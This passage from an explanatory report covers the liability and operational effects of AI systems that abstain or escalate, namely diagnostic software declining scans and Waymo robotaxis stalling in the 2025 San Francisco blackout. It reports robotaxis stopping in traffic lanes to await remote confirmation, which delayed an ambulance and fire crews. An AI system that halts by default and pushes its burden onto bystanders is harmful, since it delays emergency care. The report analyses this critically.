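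Clinics can avoid many of these referrals by taking a better picture before the patient leaves. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), which used a hand-held camera and human graders, pupil-widening eye drops cut the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. The drops take staff time and can, rarely, trigger acute glaucoma. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to 2 of 6,760 people, but chose not to use drops because a screening clinic may have no ophthalmologist on site to treat it.

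## The doctor who receives the case: malpractice and product liability

When software declines a scan and a doctor then misreads it, the injured patient can try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker. A claim against a doctor is usually for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove negligence, because careful doctors also make mistakes.

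The standard of care is the level of skill the law expects of a doctor. An English doctor meets it by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion is logical (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). The court compares the doctor with an ordinary competent specialist and makes no allowance for inexperience. In the United States, a lay jury usually hears experts from both sides and then decides whether the doctor met the standard. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

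Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

### One declined scan

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Software that looks for bleeding in the brain declines to analyze her scan because she moved during it. A radiologist reads the scan alone and sees no bleeding, so a colleague gives her a clot-dissolving drug. But she has a small bleed, which the drug makes worse, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

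To win against the radiologist, she must show that no responsible body of radiologists would have accepted this reading, and that there was a more than 50% chance a careful reading would have prevented the injury. Both points are harder to prove for declined scans, which tend to be difficult. The 259 clinicians got 38% of diagnoses wrong when the tool withheld its prediction, and a court would be unlikely to find all of those errors negligent. The contract in the earlier invented example made reviewers liable for all 200 of their errors. Negligence law would probably make them liable for fewer, and patients affected by the other errors would get nothing from the reviewers.

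Either side can use the abstention as evidence. The radiologist can cite it to show that the scan was hard to read, while the patient can reply that it was a warning and that a careful radiologist would have repeated the scan or asked a colleague. Much depends on the hospital's own rules. Berz suggests that hospitals could automatically escalate high-stakes cases to human review when a system's confidence is low. A radiologist who skipped a required review would need a good explanation, because English courts may infer negligence from an unexplained departure from established protocols.

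The hospital is liable for its employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself (vicarious liability), but the patient must first prove that the radiologist was negligent. She could also claim that the hospital's own arrangements were careless, for example because nobody had told staff what a refusal means, or because declined scans waited in a queue that no one checked. When a handoff goes wrong, this claim often describes the failure better than blaming the last person to see the image. The claim could depend on the hospital's records. Berz notes that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that had a duty to keep records and didn't, so a hospital that can't show who received a declined scan, and when, would be in a weak position.

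The maker has the easiest defence, because its software gave no wrong answer. The patient would have to argue that the refusal was a defect, perhaps because the software declines too many readable scans or because its message misleads doctors. The second argument is plausible, since some of the 259 clinicians apparently took a missing score to mean that the disease was absent.

### When the software should have abstained

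Now suppose the software accepts the blurred scan and confidently reports no bleeding. The radiologist agrees with it. The patient has to prove different things:

| Claim against | Software abstained | Software should have abstained but reported "no bleeding" |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A careful radiologist would have found the bleed or sought a second look | A careful radiologist would not have relied on the report for this scan |
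| Hospital | The radiologist was negligent, or the arrangements for declined scans were | The radiologist was negligent, the hospital chose or introduced the tool carelessly, or the tool was at fault |
| Maker | The refusal or its message was a defect | A safe product would have abstained, and this would have prevented the injury |

Berz argues that a doctor who relies on a system recommended by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, will usually have acted reasonably. A radiologist's defence on this ground weakens if the scan fell outside the system's intended use or if other evidence contradicted the result.

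If the radiologist acted reasonably, the patient may seek compensation from the AI system's maker, but British law makes that difficult. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses a July 2026 statement by legal experts on how existing English law applies to AI. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 may cover software built into a scanner, but probably not software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act's definition of a product.

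The hospital may therefore be the better party to sue. It has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains responsible even when it relies on someone else's work or product. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

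A patient who claims that an AI system should have abstained would still have trouble proving causation. Withholding the bad predictions from the 259 clinicians raised their diagnostic accuracy by only 9 percentage points, from 53% to 62%. If withholding a prediction never turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one, it corrected 9 of every 47 wrong diagnoses, or 19%. A patient with no better evidence would fall well short of the 50% threshold for proving causation.

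The patient would have a stronger case if the radiologist had recorded an opinion before seeing the software's result, as the German breast-screening safety net required for suspicious images. If the radiologist first suspected a bleed but dropped the idea when the software reported none, she could show what would have changed if the software had abstained.

### The liability-sink argument

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a doctor can absorb liability for a system she doesn't control, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine.

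Their argument starts from the usual arrangement, where software recommends a treatment and a doctor accepts or replaces it. Makers have reason to prefer this because decision support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that makes the diagnosis. NHS guidance leaves the final decision to a healthcare professional, who may be legally accountable for it. But the doctor may not know, for example, that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the system's advice may make her doubt her own judgement.

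The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A negligence claim against her needs less evidence than a claim against the maker, which requires costly experts to find a defect in opaque software. Her employer can also pay the damages. She can seek a contribution from the maker only by showing that it was liable too, and the maker may have excluded such claims by contract. Even if the hospital pays, the court has found her at fault. Lawton and colleagues warn that doctors involved in such incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress.

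The argument fits a declined scan less well. The radiologist has no recommendation to accept or reject, so she makes an ordinary diagnosis, with as much control over it as she had before the software arrived. But she doesn't control the threshold for declining scans, the number declined or the time allowed for each. She is closest to being a liability sink if the software keeps the easy scans and leaves her the hard ones, and a court then judges her misses as if they came from a normal mix of scans.

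Lawton and colleagues discuss insurance schemes that would pool the risk between doctors and software companies. They also suggest that software could predict the effects of different treatments instead of recommending one, and that the UK should extend product liability to software. Of the three, pooling seems most useful for declined cases, provided the scheme covers them, because it could compensate patients without a dispute over whether a refusal was a defect. Replacing recommendations with predictions would change little for these cases, since a system that declines a case already leaves the decision to the doctor.

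In a 2025 brief in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that doctors have to use AI to reduce errors, yet remain responsible for deciding when to override it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and opaque software makes it hard to tell which is which. The brief recommends checklists, simulation training and feedback on the results of earlier decisions. *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* in Medical Economics reports that the brief also calls for clearer laws on responsibility.

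Software that declines the cases it handles worst would relieve part of this burden, because it would leave fewer bad recommendations for the doctor to catch. A researcher quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) wants systems to show their uncertainty so that doctors don't have to second-guess "a tool that sounds certain". Doctors would still have to judge whether to trust the remaining, confident answers.

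### How mock jurors assign blame

Michael Bernstein and colleagues have tested how AI affects the blame that lay people put on radiologists. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed lung abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and in the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, with or without information about its error rate. The results for the brain bleed include these:

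| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 79% of jurors in the lung case sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with it.

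None of the versions had software that declined the scan. The version without AI comes closest, and the version in which the AI also missed the bleed resembles a system that answered when it should have abstained. A confident wrong answer might therefore protect a radiologist slightly better than an abstention, though the six-point gap could easily be chance in a study of this size.

Overriding a correct flag is much legally riskier for the radiologist, and abstention removes that possibility. Suppose the software would have flagged a share q of the bleeds she missed if it had not abstained. On average, 73q + 50(1 − q) percent of jurors would then side with the patient. This exceeds 56% once q is above about a quarter, so abstention would protect her unless the software would have missed roughly three-quarters or more of those bleeds. But jurors might also treat an "uncertain" message as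 a warning, which would raise the 56%.

The radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged versions of the brain-bleed case in which AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The extra reading reduced the blame even though the patient's injury was the same in both versions.

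Fear of blame can itself create extra work and harm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether medical experts judge differently from lay people. They asked 248 German physicians, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

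When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting its advice lowered the doctor's average reasonableness rating from 5.45 to 4.74 among Americans and from 6.03 to 5.31 among German physicians. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found similar results among 2,000 Americans. All the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so even doctors who rejected standard advice were rated fairly reasonable on average. If the AI abstains, the doctor avoids the risk of rejecting standard advice but has no AI recommendation to cite in her defence.

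All these participants read short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation. The studies show fairly consistently that people blame doctors for disagreeing with AI, but the percentages are a poor guide to how a real trial would end.

If liability made doctors more careful, that could still be a reason to put it on them. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases before and after seeing advice from ChatGPT. Those told that they were fully responsible got 59.6% of final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Another group, who were reminded about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% right.

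The study had only 24 physicians in each group, so full responsibility could have raised accuracy by up to 10 points or lowered it by up to 9. Still, the results suggest that a well-timed prompt may do more than a general warning about liability. A handoff message could include such a prompt, although when the AI declines a case, the doctor has no AI opinion to compare with her own.

### Few claims and fewer judgments

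There are too few real cases to test these predictions. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received complaints about misuse of AI. There seems to be no published judgment about a scan that software declined.

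Settlements partly explain the shortage of judgments. NHS Resolution resolved a record 84% of clinical negligence claims without formal legal proceedings in 2025/26, and most malpractice cases in the United States also settle outside the public record. The shortage is therefore weak evidence either that doctors are legally safe or that they are absorbing the makers' liability. Research hasn't filled the gap. Only 3% of studies in the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* mentioned malpractice.

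One American case supports Lawton and colleagues. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer whose software had expressly declined a case could probably make the same argument more easily.

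In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when a patient is harmed even though the physician used an AI product as intended. It wants makers to bear the liability, along with hospitals and insurers that require the use of a product. Such laws might not protect a doctor who reads a scan the AI declined, because the maker could argue that the doctor's reading caused the injury, not its product.

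### Doctors were liable before AI

Radiologists were responsible for difficult scans long before software began to decline them. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports an NHS evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays. Liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical worry before the system arrived. After using it, they were comfortable overriding it and thought liability would be no more of an issue than before. They could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray.

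Some German physicians expect AI to lower their legal risk by improving the record of their decisions. But in a survey of European radiologists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to carry legal responsibility for AI errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The reply is convincing when software adds a warning to work the doctor would have done anyway, because she learns that the image is difficult and can take more time or ask for help. The reply is weaker when a hospital has used the software to cut staff, because the colleague she would have asked may no longer be there. In that case, the uncertainty flag leaves a record that she was warned but gives her no way to act on the warning.

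### What EU law changes for a handoff

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats even standalone software as a product, which removes the main obstacle that British patients face. A maker can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the software, for instance through updates. An injured patient could rely on this rule if an update made the software unsafe by having it give results for scans it used to decline.

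The directive makes it easier to prove that a system should have abstained. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the confidence score and the threshold for her scan. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

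In the EU, a maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a radiologist was also at fault, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. It also can't limit the patient's rights by contract. A licence like the one in Alabama would protect the maker less there, although the maker could still use it as evidence of how it meant doctors to use the software.

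These changes help patients most when the software should have abstained but didn't. If it rightly declined the scan and said so clearly, there is probably no defect, and the patient is left with a negligence claim against the doctor or hospital under national law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission has withdrawn it. Makers may therefore respond to the new rules by having their software decline more cases. The eye-screening company that accepts liability for its software's results has the same incentive.

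The AI Act's human-oversight duty covers design and staffing. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a declined scan, this favours sending a clear message to a trained radiologist over leaving a blank field in a shared queue. But the Act doesn't specify when a system must abstain or how many declined cases one doctor can receive.

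Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for a malpractice dispute, since the Product Liability Directive gives patients three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the best evidence of whether the software declined a scan.

EU lawmakers have postponed the oversight duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The 2028 date applies to diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Once the duty applies, a maker that ignores it may find it harder to defend a product liability claim, because a court can presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury. Until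 August 2028, a patient who believes that a hospital sent her scan to an untrained or overloaded reader must rely mainly on national negligence law.

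## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A robotaxi that stops to ask for help may be blocking a traffic lane with an ambulance behind it, whereas a scan that software declines can wait in a queue without getting in anyone's way. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped for more than two minutes nearly 1,600 times. Most of the harm came from waiting, which is the easiest kind to leave out when adding up the total harm.

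A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software is uncertain, so it sends a request to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who may be thousands of miles away. The assistant gives guidance but doesn't steer. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that state rules distinguish these assistants from "remote drivers", who drive the car from a distance. Remote assistance is a form of escalation because the car can wait for a reply before continuing.

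Requests for a "confirmation check" caused most of the trouble. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but may still request a check before the car crosses. The software has already chosen an action when it sends the request, and the assistant approves it or suggests something else. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

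### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The times below come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators in February on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the burning electricity substation that caused the blackout. The first unit arrives two minutes later, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it to make room for other units. |
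| About 3:00 | Dispatchers at the 911 centre start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 | Staff ask the hotline to have that car moved. |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. Robotaxi companies receive a message to avoid the area, and another at 5:37. |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo that is fully blocking Grant Avenue and holding up a fire unit. |
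| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service. Staff call again about the ambulance, to ask when Waymo's field team will arrive. |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't record what happened to the patient.

After Waymo suspended the service, its cars still had to be cleared from the streets. Waymo says it told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8 p.m. Their 31 calls took a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

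The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. The December blackout was unusually large, but Waymo had already had a warning that its hotline could fail.

### Stoppages, cars and retrievals

Waymo was slow to release figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* describes a conference in January 2026 at which a company representative refused to tell the state's utilities commission how many cars had stalled, because the number was a trade secret. Waymo later disclosed in written comments that it had 829 cars in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, and that 96% of these stoppages ended when the car drove on without anyone having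 to retrieve it.

Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so the stoppages averaged almost two per car, though some cars may have had none and others several. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly counts stoppages as vehicles when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, makes the same mistake.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stoppages add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars, and the true total could be far higher. Waymo treats the duration and location of each stoppage as confidential, so the city can't check which ones were near fire stations or on bus routes. Those details matter more than the count for measuring how well an abstention policy works in an emergency.

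The other 4% comes to about 64 stoppages. This matches the figures a Waymo spokesperson gave KQED, which were 62 retrievals by the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which first responders moved a car. But the city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved one, and thinks there were more because firefighters don't always file reports during an emergency. The two sides may also count differently. If a firefighter moved a car a few metres and it then drove on, Waymo could have recorded that the stoppage ended without a retrieval.

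In its defense, Waymo mainly cites the more than 7,000 dark signals its cars successfully crossed that day. This is good evidence that the software could usually handle them, but it doesn't show that the cars caused little delay. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely could count as both a crossing and a stoppage. The company hasn't said how many crossings involved a request or how long those requests took.

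City records contain 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. Most were reported in calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. The blackout itself also caused traffic jams, and SFMTA concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

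### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. A simple queueing model shows why a spike can cause such long delays.

Suppose c assistants are on duty and each clears μ requests a minute, so together they can clear cμ. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ a minute. If λ is below cμ, requests arrive independently and handling times vary at random (in the standard exponential way), then a request that can't be answered at once waits on average

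1 / (cμ − λ) minutes

With 70 assistants who each clear one request a minute, this wait is 6 seconds when 60 requests arrive a minute, 12 seconds at 65 and one minute at 69. A 15% increase in requests, from 60 to 69, makes the wait ten times as long. At 60 requests a minute, staff are busy 86% of the time and callers wait only 6 seconds, so a manager might reasonably think the service had spare capacity.

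Above 70 requests a minute, the queue never settles, so the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows by λ − cμ every minute. If 100 requests arrive a minute and the assistants clear 70, the backlog grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 300/70, or about 4.3 minutes. Less than five minutes into the surge, new requests face a wait of more than two minutes, long enough to count as one of Waymo's stoppages.

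The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests then fell to 50 a minute, well within the assistants' capacity, the assistants would still need 15 minutes to clear the 300 waiting cars.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes a constant rate of requests. In a real fleet, waiting cars don't reach more dark signals, so requests slow down and the backlog levels off. By then, however, a large part of the fleet has stopped, which is still a problem for everyone else on the road.

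### Many cars with the same question

On an ordinary day, one car needs help with a double-parked lorry and another with a strange traffic cone. These requests are largely unrelated, so they spread out over time. If they average 49 a minute and arrive independently, their standard deviation is the square root of 49, or 7. Seventy assistants can handle 70 requests a minute, which is three standard deviations above the average, and requests would exceed that in about one minute in 500. The excess would usually be a few cars, which the assistants would clear almost at once.

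In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. If one in eight of 829 cars sends a request in the same minute, about 104 requests arrive, and similar numbers may follow in each of the next two minutes. Past averages are almost no help in predicting such a surge, because eight hours at 100 requests a minute would raise the average for a whole year only from 49 to about 49.05.

The mismatch gets worse as the fleet grows. When cars request help independently, the random ups and downs partly cancel out, so a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare assistants. But when every car meets the same problem, the surge in requests grows in proportion to the fleet. A confirmation check that caused little trouble with a hundred cars can therefore block streets with a thousand, even if the software and the assistants work as well as before. This is why SFMTA wants the state's planning requirements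 to scale with fleet size.

Waymo told the March hearing that it can add assistants when demand rises. That helps only if the extra people are available within minutes. In the invented example, the company would need 102 assistants to cut the average wait to 30 seconds at 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, the extra 32 would have almost nothing to do.

KQED reported that, as of March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. It is unclear how many operators work at any one time. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give supervisors the ratio of operators to cars.

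Simple queueing models also ignore that cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can waste the assistants' time, because a car whose request has just been answered may be stuck behind one that is still waiting. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning remote requests elsewhere in the industry, and he thinks they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also suggested that the wireless network might have failed, or that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's later explanation supports the backlog theory but doesn't rule out that the other problems contributed.

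A better policy would have made the cars' requests for help depend on the length of the queue, as Lykouris and Weng proposed for content moderation. The penalty for declining, Chow's d, may be close to zero when an assistant answers in a few seconds and the road is empty, but it is much larger when the answer takes five minutes and the car is in front of a fire engine. Once the queue is that long, a car should cross if it has fairly high confidence that it can do so safely, and otherwise pull over before requesting help.

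Under the engineering standard that divides automated driving into levels, a level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith also argues that if a Waymo simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably a better description, since a level 3 system depends on a person to take over. His underlying point, that stopping isn't automatically the safe choice, matters more than the label.

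### Who dealt with the stopped cars

The cars' requests for help were meant to go to remote assistants, some of whom work in the Philippines. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people there to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had made no difference during the blackout. The queueing model supports his answer, because it depends on how many assistants are working and how fast they work, not on where they are. But the hearing revealed little about the assistants' work that evening, such as how many requests each one handled or whether their answers got worse under pressure. In other studies, reviewers became less accurate as their workload grew.

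When the assistants fell behind, the work passed to people who had never agreed to do it. San Francisco's 911 dispatchers took 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than average. Very few were about robotaxis, but the time dispatchers spent on Waymo's hotline was equivalent to losing one dispatcher for about half the period from 3 to 8 p.m.

To move a stalled car, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the remote operator can't move it, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. The fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507, so any firefighter driving a Waymo was unavailable for other work. City officials complained that their crews had become "default roadside assistance".

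Passengers on Muni, the city's public transport system, also lost time. Stalled Waymos blocked Muni vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, and one Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late. If it had 40 people on board, they lost about 27 hours in total. Controllers reported other cases verbally that were missing from the written records. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, testified that he got stuck in heavy rain behind a Waymo that had stopped in the middle of the road.

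Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The subsidy is probably small in wages, since 2 hours and 36 minutes of a dispatcher's time costs little. It is much larger if it includes the other work dispatchers and firefighters would have been doing, and they provide it in emergencies, when their time is scarcest. Waymo decides how many assistants to employ and when its cars should request help, but the city bears part of the loss if those decisions turn out badly.

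At the hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed that cities shouldn't have to rely on first responders to move its cars. One said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", which is an apology rather than a promise to pay. The work fell to firefighters and dispatchers, but they were not liability sinks in the way a doctor can be, because nobody was trying to hold them legally responsible for the cars.

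The case for Waymo is its crash record. The company says its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do over the same distance. One evening of blocked streets, even with the delayed ambulance, looks minor compared with that benefit, and a city that banned the cars over that evening could easily end up with more people in hospital.

However, crash statistics don't include the harm to a patient who waits longer for an ambulance or the damage from a fire that burns longer. The city can have both a low crash rate and better emergency planning, since better planning is unlikely to make the cars crash more. The crash record is a strong argument for keeping the service, but it doesn't explain why dispatchers had to wait on hold.

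### Software changes and the 30-second rule

Waymo's first response was to reduce the number of requests cars send to assistants. It sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This suits the problem well because one update can replace hundreds of similar requests. The update raises coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, but assistants can no longer catch errors in crossings that cars make without a request. The 7,000 crossings suggest that such errors were rare, though a crowded, dark junction leaves little room for error.

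Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. It would not say how many people it had added. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that.

California had already passed a law on the subject. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the blackout. It places these duties on companies whose cars run without a human operator inside:

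- A remote human operator must answer calls to the emergency hotline within 30 seconds, at any hour when one of the company's cars is on a public road.
- Every car must have a two-way voice link through which a first responder can also reach an operator within 30 seconds.
- The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it.
- If officials send an emergency message to clear an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

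If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it and training in how to use it. A company that doesn't certify full compliance can't renew its permit or expand the conditions in which its cars operate. Police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and the company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

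A 30-second limit on answering calls would have saved the dispatcher most of her 53 minutes, if she spent them mainly on hold. It might have helped the ambulance less. Staff asked the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and someone evidently took the request, but 27 minutes later the car was still there and staff were still trying to find out when the field team would come. The operator's duty to move the car or let a responder move it would probably have mattered more to that patient than how quickly the hotline answered.

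The law also sets no time limit for answering the cars' own requests for remote assistance, which is where the trouble began. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in these requests had slowed its hotline too. A company short of staff could meet the 30-second rule by moving people to the hotline, but this would leave more cars waiting in the road and give first responders more reasons to call. The two-minute rule limits only how long the company can take to send the instruction, and a car boxed in behind others may be unable to obey it.

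California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that set training standards for remote staff and require companies to report vehicle immobilisations. The department can now limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Remote assistants must hold a driver's licence, but Sidley notes that the final rules dropped a proposal to require a special permit too. A permit requirement could have made it harder to bring in more assistants during a surge.

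In a separate proceeding, the city has asked the utilities commission for mandatory emergency plans, joint exercises with local agencies and public data on stoppages. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for plans for when assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. AB 1777 doesn't make companies reimburse cities for the time city crews spend on stalled cars, so the subsidy Smith describes remains.

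### Fireworks and floods

Three days after the law took effect, Waymo's cars jammed again. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, but no injuries were reported. Crowds caused this jam, so an update about dark traffic lights couldn't have helped.

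*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state asking for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. Those examples support its record at large planned events, but the July 4th fireworks were also planned.

Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. Barmann mentions a glitch earlier in the year that let them drive into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio. In November, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo stressed that there were no injuries or collisions. Such failures put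 people at risk of a crash, so simply instructing the cars to stop less often would be a poor response to the blackout.

A week after the freeway ban began, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water gushing from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Not driving into the floodwater was sensible, given what had happened in San Antonio, but the car stopped in a bad place. Elsewhere, a passenger said he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and that he could no longer get through to customer support. He guessed too many people were calling at once. Waymo then suspended its service for the rest of the day.

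Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service in advance. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecasts of storms and exceptionally high tides. This is abstention by the whole fleet, with coverage of zero. It keeps the cars out of the traffic lanes and requires no work from assistants or firefighters. The burden falls on passengers, who have to travel some other way, but they get some notice.

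Lurie, who had already asked people to avoid unnecessary journeys, welcomed the decision. Such a pause causes little hardship while people have many other ways to travel. Smith and Wansley also want emergency plans to account for "mass dependence" on automated vehicles. If many people in a city no longer owned a car, suspending the service before a flood could leave them with no way to get out.

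## Cars that hand control back to the driver: where the law puts the blame

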